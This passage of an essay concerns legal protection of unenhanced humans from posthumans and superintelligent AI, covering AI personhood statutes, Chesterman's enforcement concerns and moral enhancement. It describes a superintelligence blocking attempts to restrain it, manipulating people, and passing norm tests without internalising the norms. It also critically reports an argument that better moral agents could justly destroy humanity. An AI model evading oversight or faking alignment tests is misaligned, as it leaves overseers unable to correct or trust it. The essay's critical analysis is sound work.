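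A constitution could forbid new tests for existing citizens and their children, but it would also have to be hard to amend. If an amendment needed three-quarters of all votes and posthumans eventually made up nine-tenths of the city, they could repeal the protection without any human votes. The constitution could also require a majority of human voters, but officials would then have to classify everyone as human or posthuman. Common citizenship was meant to make that unnecessary, and it would be very difficult if people formed a continuum.

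In law, a person is anything that can have legal rights and duties, including a company. AI systems are not legal persons under current US law, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), and four states have passed statutes that stop judges from recognising them as such. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), which dates from 2022, states that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", and North Dakota passed its own ban in 2023. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids governmental entities to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, and the definitions in Utah Code (2026) include the courts and the Legislature among those entities. In April 2026, Tennessee passed a law excluding AI and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the state's code, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). The Ohio General Assembly's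 *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems nonsentient, but it was still a bill in June 2026. A court had not yet decided the Nonhuman Rights Project's challenge to Utah's law at that time, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

Utah's statute covers AI and any other "member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being", and it defines a human being as a member of *Homo sapiens*. A posthuman altered enough to belong to a new species would apparently have no legal personhood in Utah, however well she could reason. A posthuman legislature could use the same text to deny personhood to humans by changing only the definition of a human being.

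The Regulatory Review objects that none of the state laws and bills expires or provides for scientific review, and suggests that legislators should have to reauthorise such a ban after ten years. That seems a good rule for laws that exclude someone but would be a bad one for laws that protect someone. If a ban on slavery lapsed every ten years, posthumans would have regular opportunities not to renew it.

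Even a permanent protection needs someone willing to enforce it. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified in 1870, forbids American states to deny anyone the vote because of race. But southern states kept most of their black citizens from voting from the 1890s until Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965 and the federal government enforced it. Black southerners eventually got help from a government stronger than the states mistreating them, but unenhanced humans might have no government strong enough to protect them from posthumans.

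### When the police cannot arrest a posthuman

Suppose the 10,000 enhanced residents keep improving until they exceed their neighbours by as much as humans exceed chimpanzees. The council still has 90 ordinary members, but posthumans draft every complicated bill because nobody else can, and they know in advance which argument will persuade each councillor. Most of the judges are still unenhanced. When a woman accuses a posthuman of forcing her to work, the evidence is in records that only posthumans understand, so the judge has to decide which posthuman expert to believe. If he rules in her favour, the police have to enforce the ruling against someone who predicted the raid a week earlier and designed the police radios. The woman can no longer count on any of these officials to protect her, even though humans hold as many offices as before.

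The city could delay this by buying only police equipment that officers can repair themselves and telling its courts to disregard evidence that nobody can explain to a jury. Such rules would make the city less efficient. They would probably be effective against people several times as clever as the police, but of little use against beings who could think of something the rules did not cover.

In *From Slaves to Synths*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) questions whether human law could constrain a superintelligence at all. He writes that licensing, liability and sanctions "presume enforceability" because they depend on the state's ability to compel obedience. A superintelligence might predict and block any attempt to limit it, or manipulate people into serving its goals. He thinks an off switch is reassuring only while machines can still make mistakes.

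Chesterman describes four policies that states could adopt on legal personality. They could reserve it for humans and human institutions, or go further and make it a crime to create self-aware or self-replicating machines. They could let machines act on behalf of humans in limited fields, such as trading and logistics, but never in their own name. Or they could agree on an international charter to keep their rules consistent as standards change. States would have to adopt any of these policies while they could still enforce them. A superintelligence that nobody could restrain would not need legal personality, so withholding it would be no threat. A ban would have to succeed everywhere, but Chesterman warns that bans may drive a technology underground or abroad.

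He also discusses training machines to internalise legal and moral norms, so that law would serve as education. Nobody would then have to overpower the machine later, but its makers would have to know that the training had worked. A machine clever enough to evade the law might also be clever enough to pass their tests without having internalised the norms.

Legal personality might make powerful AI easier to govern. As AI Frontiers explains, an agent with its own goals needs money and computing power to pursue them, so the threat of losing those resources could give it a reason to obey the law, whether or not it is conscious. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman objects that ordering a machine to pay damages is an empty formality if it owns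 nothing, and that its makers could use its legal status to escape blame. A superintelligence would pose a different problem, because it might own a great deal that no official could seize. A fine could deter an AI trader in the city's early period but not a system that controlled the city's bank records.

Once the gap is this large, only other posthumans can protect humans from a posthuman. Some might do so out of self-interest, since a posthuman from an early generation, already much slower than the latest ones, would have reason to want courts that protect the slow. Bostrom's continuum could therefore help even in a society that posthumans controlled, if the continuum extended down to humans. If a wide gap separated humans from the least capable posthuman, the posthumans could agree to protect one another and leave humans out. Even if they included humans, the humans would remain under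 the domination of their protectors. Chesterman thinks people may eventually have to ask whether superintelligent machines will recognise humans as legal persons.

### Making powerful beings good

Bostrom considers someone who wants to create, or become, a being so capable that it could take over the planet, alone or with a few others like it. He thinks the creator would have a duty to ensure that the being had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies, rather than relying on ordinary institutions. A programmer, for example, should have to make a strong case that launching a supposedly friendly superintelligence would be safer than the alternative.

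Whether a system passes the test depends largely on the alternative to launching it. If a rival is about to launch a system with a 20 per cent chance of enslaving everyone, then launching one with a 10 per cent chance first might be safer, though still dangerous. If the alternative is that everybody waits another twenty years, the same system should probably fail. The programmer has an interest in the answer, so someone else should decide. The duty would be even harder to apply to a person who wanted to become such a being, because she would be vouching for her own character, which might change along with her abilities.

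Moral enhancement could deliberately produce humane inclinations. Archer defines it as anything that makes a person more likely to do good acts for the right reasons. Douglas has argued that it would tend to benefit other people, so the usual objection that enhancement harms the unenhanced would not apply. Archer agrees that unenhanced people would suffer fewer wrongs, receive more kindness and feel better for living in a world with moral enhancement.

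But Archer argues that unenhanced people would also lose something, because people judge one another partly by what most people manage to do. Suppose most of the city's residents give 2 per cent of their income to charity, and a bus driver's neighbours admire her for giving 3. If moral enhancement raised the usual amount to 20 per cent, the same gift would make her look stingy. The enhanced might expect less of her, but Archer thinks this would create a two-tier morality in which they treated people like her as children. Reliably good people would also have an advantage in finding spouses, friends and jobs.

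Unenhanced voters might choose to appoint only morally enhanced judges and police officers, because they would want officials who never took bribes. Within a generation, everyone responsible for restraining the enhanced could be enhanced too. This would be harmless only if moral enhancement made them fair to everyone. Archer notes that one study found that the brain chemical oxytocin increased trust and cooperation, while another found that it promoted favouritism towards one's own group. A posthuman enhanced with oxytocin might be devoted to other posthumans and care very little about humans.

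Rakić and Ćirković (2016), in *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, have more confidence in the method. They want people to create morally enhanced post-persons because they think the other likely futures are extinction and totalitarian rule. In their view, post-persons would rank above humans partly because post-persons would always act on their moral beliefs, which humans often fail to do. They also think post-persons would be unlikely to harm humans severely. They reason that post-persons would presumably feel a duty to the humans who made their existence possible, and that if even humans have moral inhibitions about annihilating lower species, morally better beings should be even less likely to annihilate humans. But humans have wiped out many species despite these inhibitions, and a post-person might think that owning humans and looking after them well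 did them no severe harm.

Rakić and Ćirković then argue that if morally enhanced post-persons destroyed humanity, they would be morally justified, because they make better moral judgements than humans. But someone with better judgement overall can still be wrong in a particular case. Suppose post-persons answer 95 out of 100 yes-or-no moral questions correctly and humans answer 80, with independent errors. On average they will disagree on 23, and the humans will be right on 4 of those, which is more than one in six. That is a high risk of error for an act that nobody could undo. The argument also makes moral enhancement useless as a safeguard, because humans who saw post-persons enslaving people could not tell whether the enhancement had failed or was working as intended.

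Rakić and Ćirković insist that moral enhancement must be voluntary, because a state that imposed it would take away people's freedom. They note that Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu once argued for making it compulsory, because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. In the city's early period, the police could deal with a few ruthless people who refused it, but among vastly more capable beings, a single ruthless one might be able to enslave everyone else.

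A licence might be a workable compromise. Moral enhancement would be required only of people who wanted abilities above a certain level, and they would have to accept it first, just as airline pilots have to pass a medical examination before they can fly. The city would have to introduce the licence while it was still strong enough to turn applicants down, and it would need a test of character that a very clever applicant could not fake.
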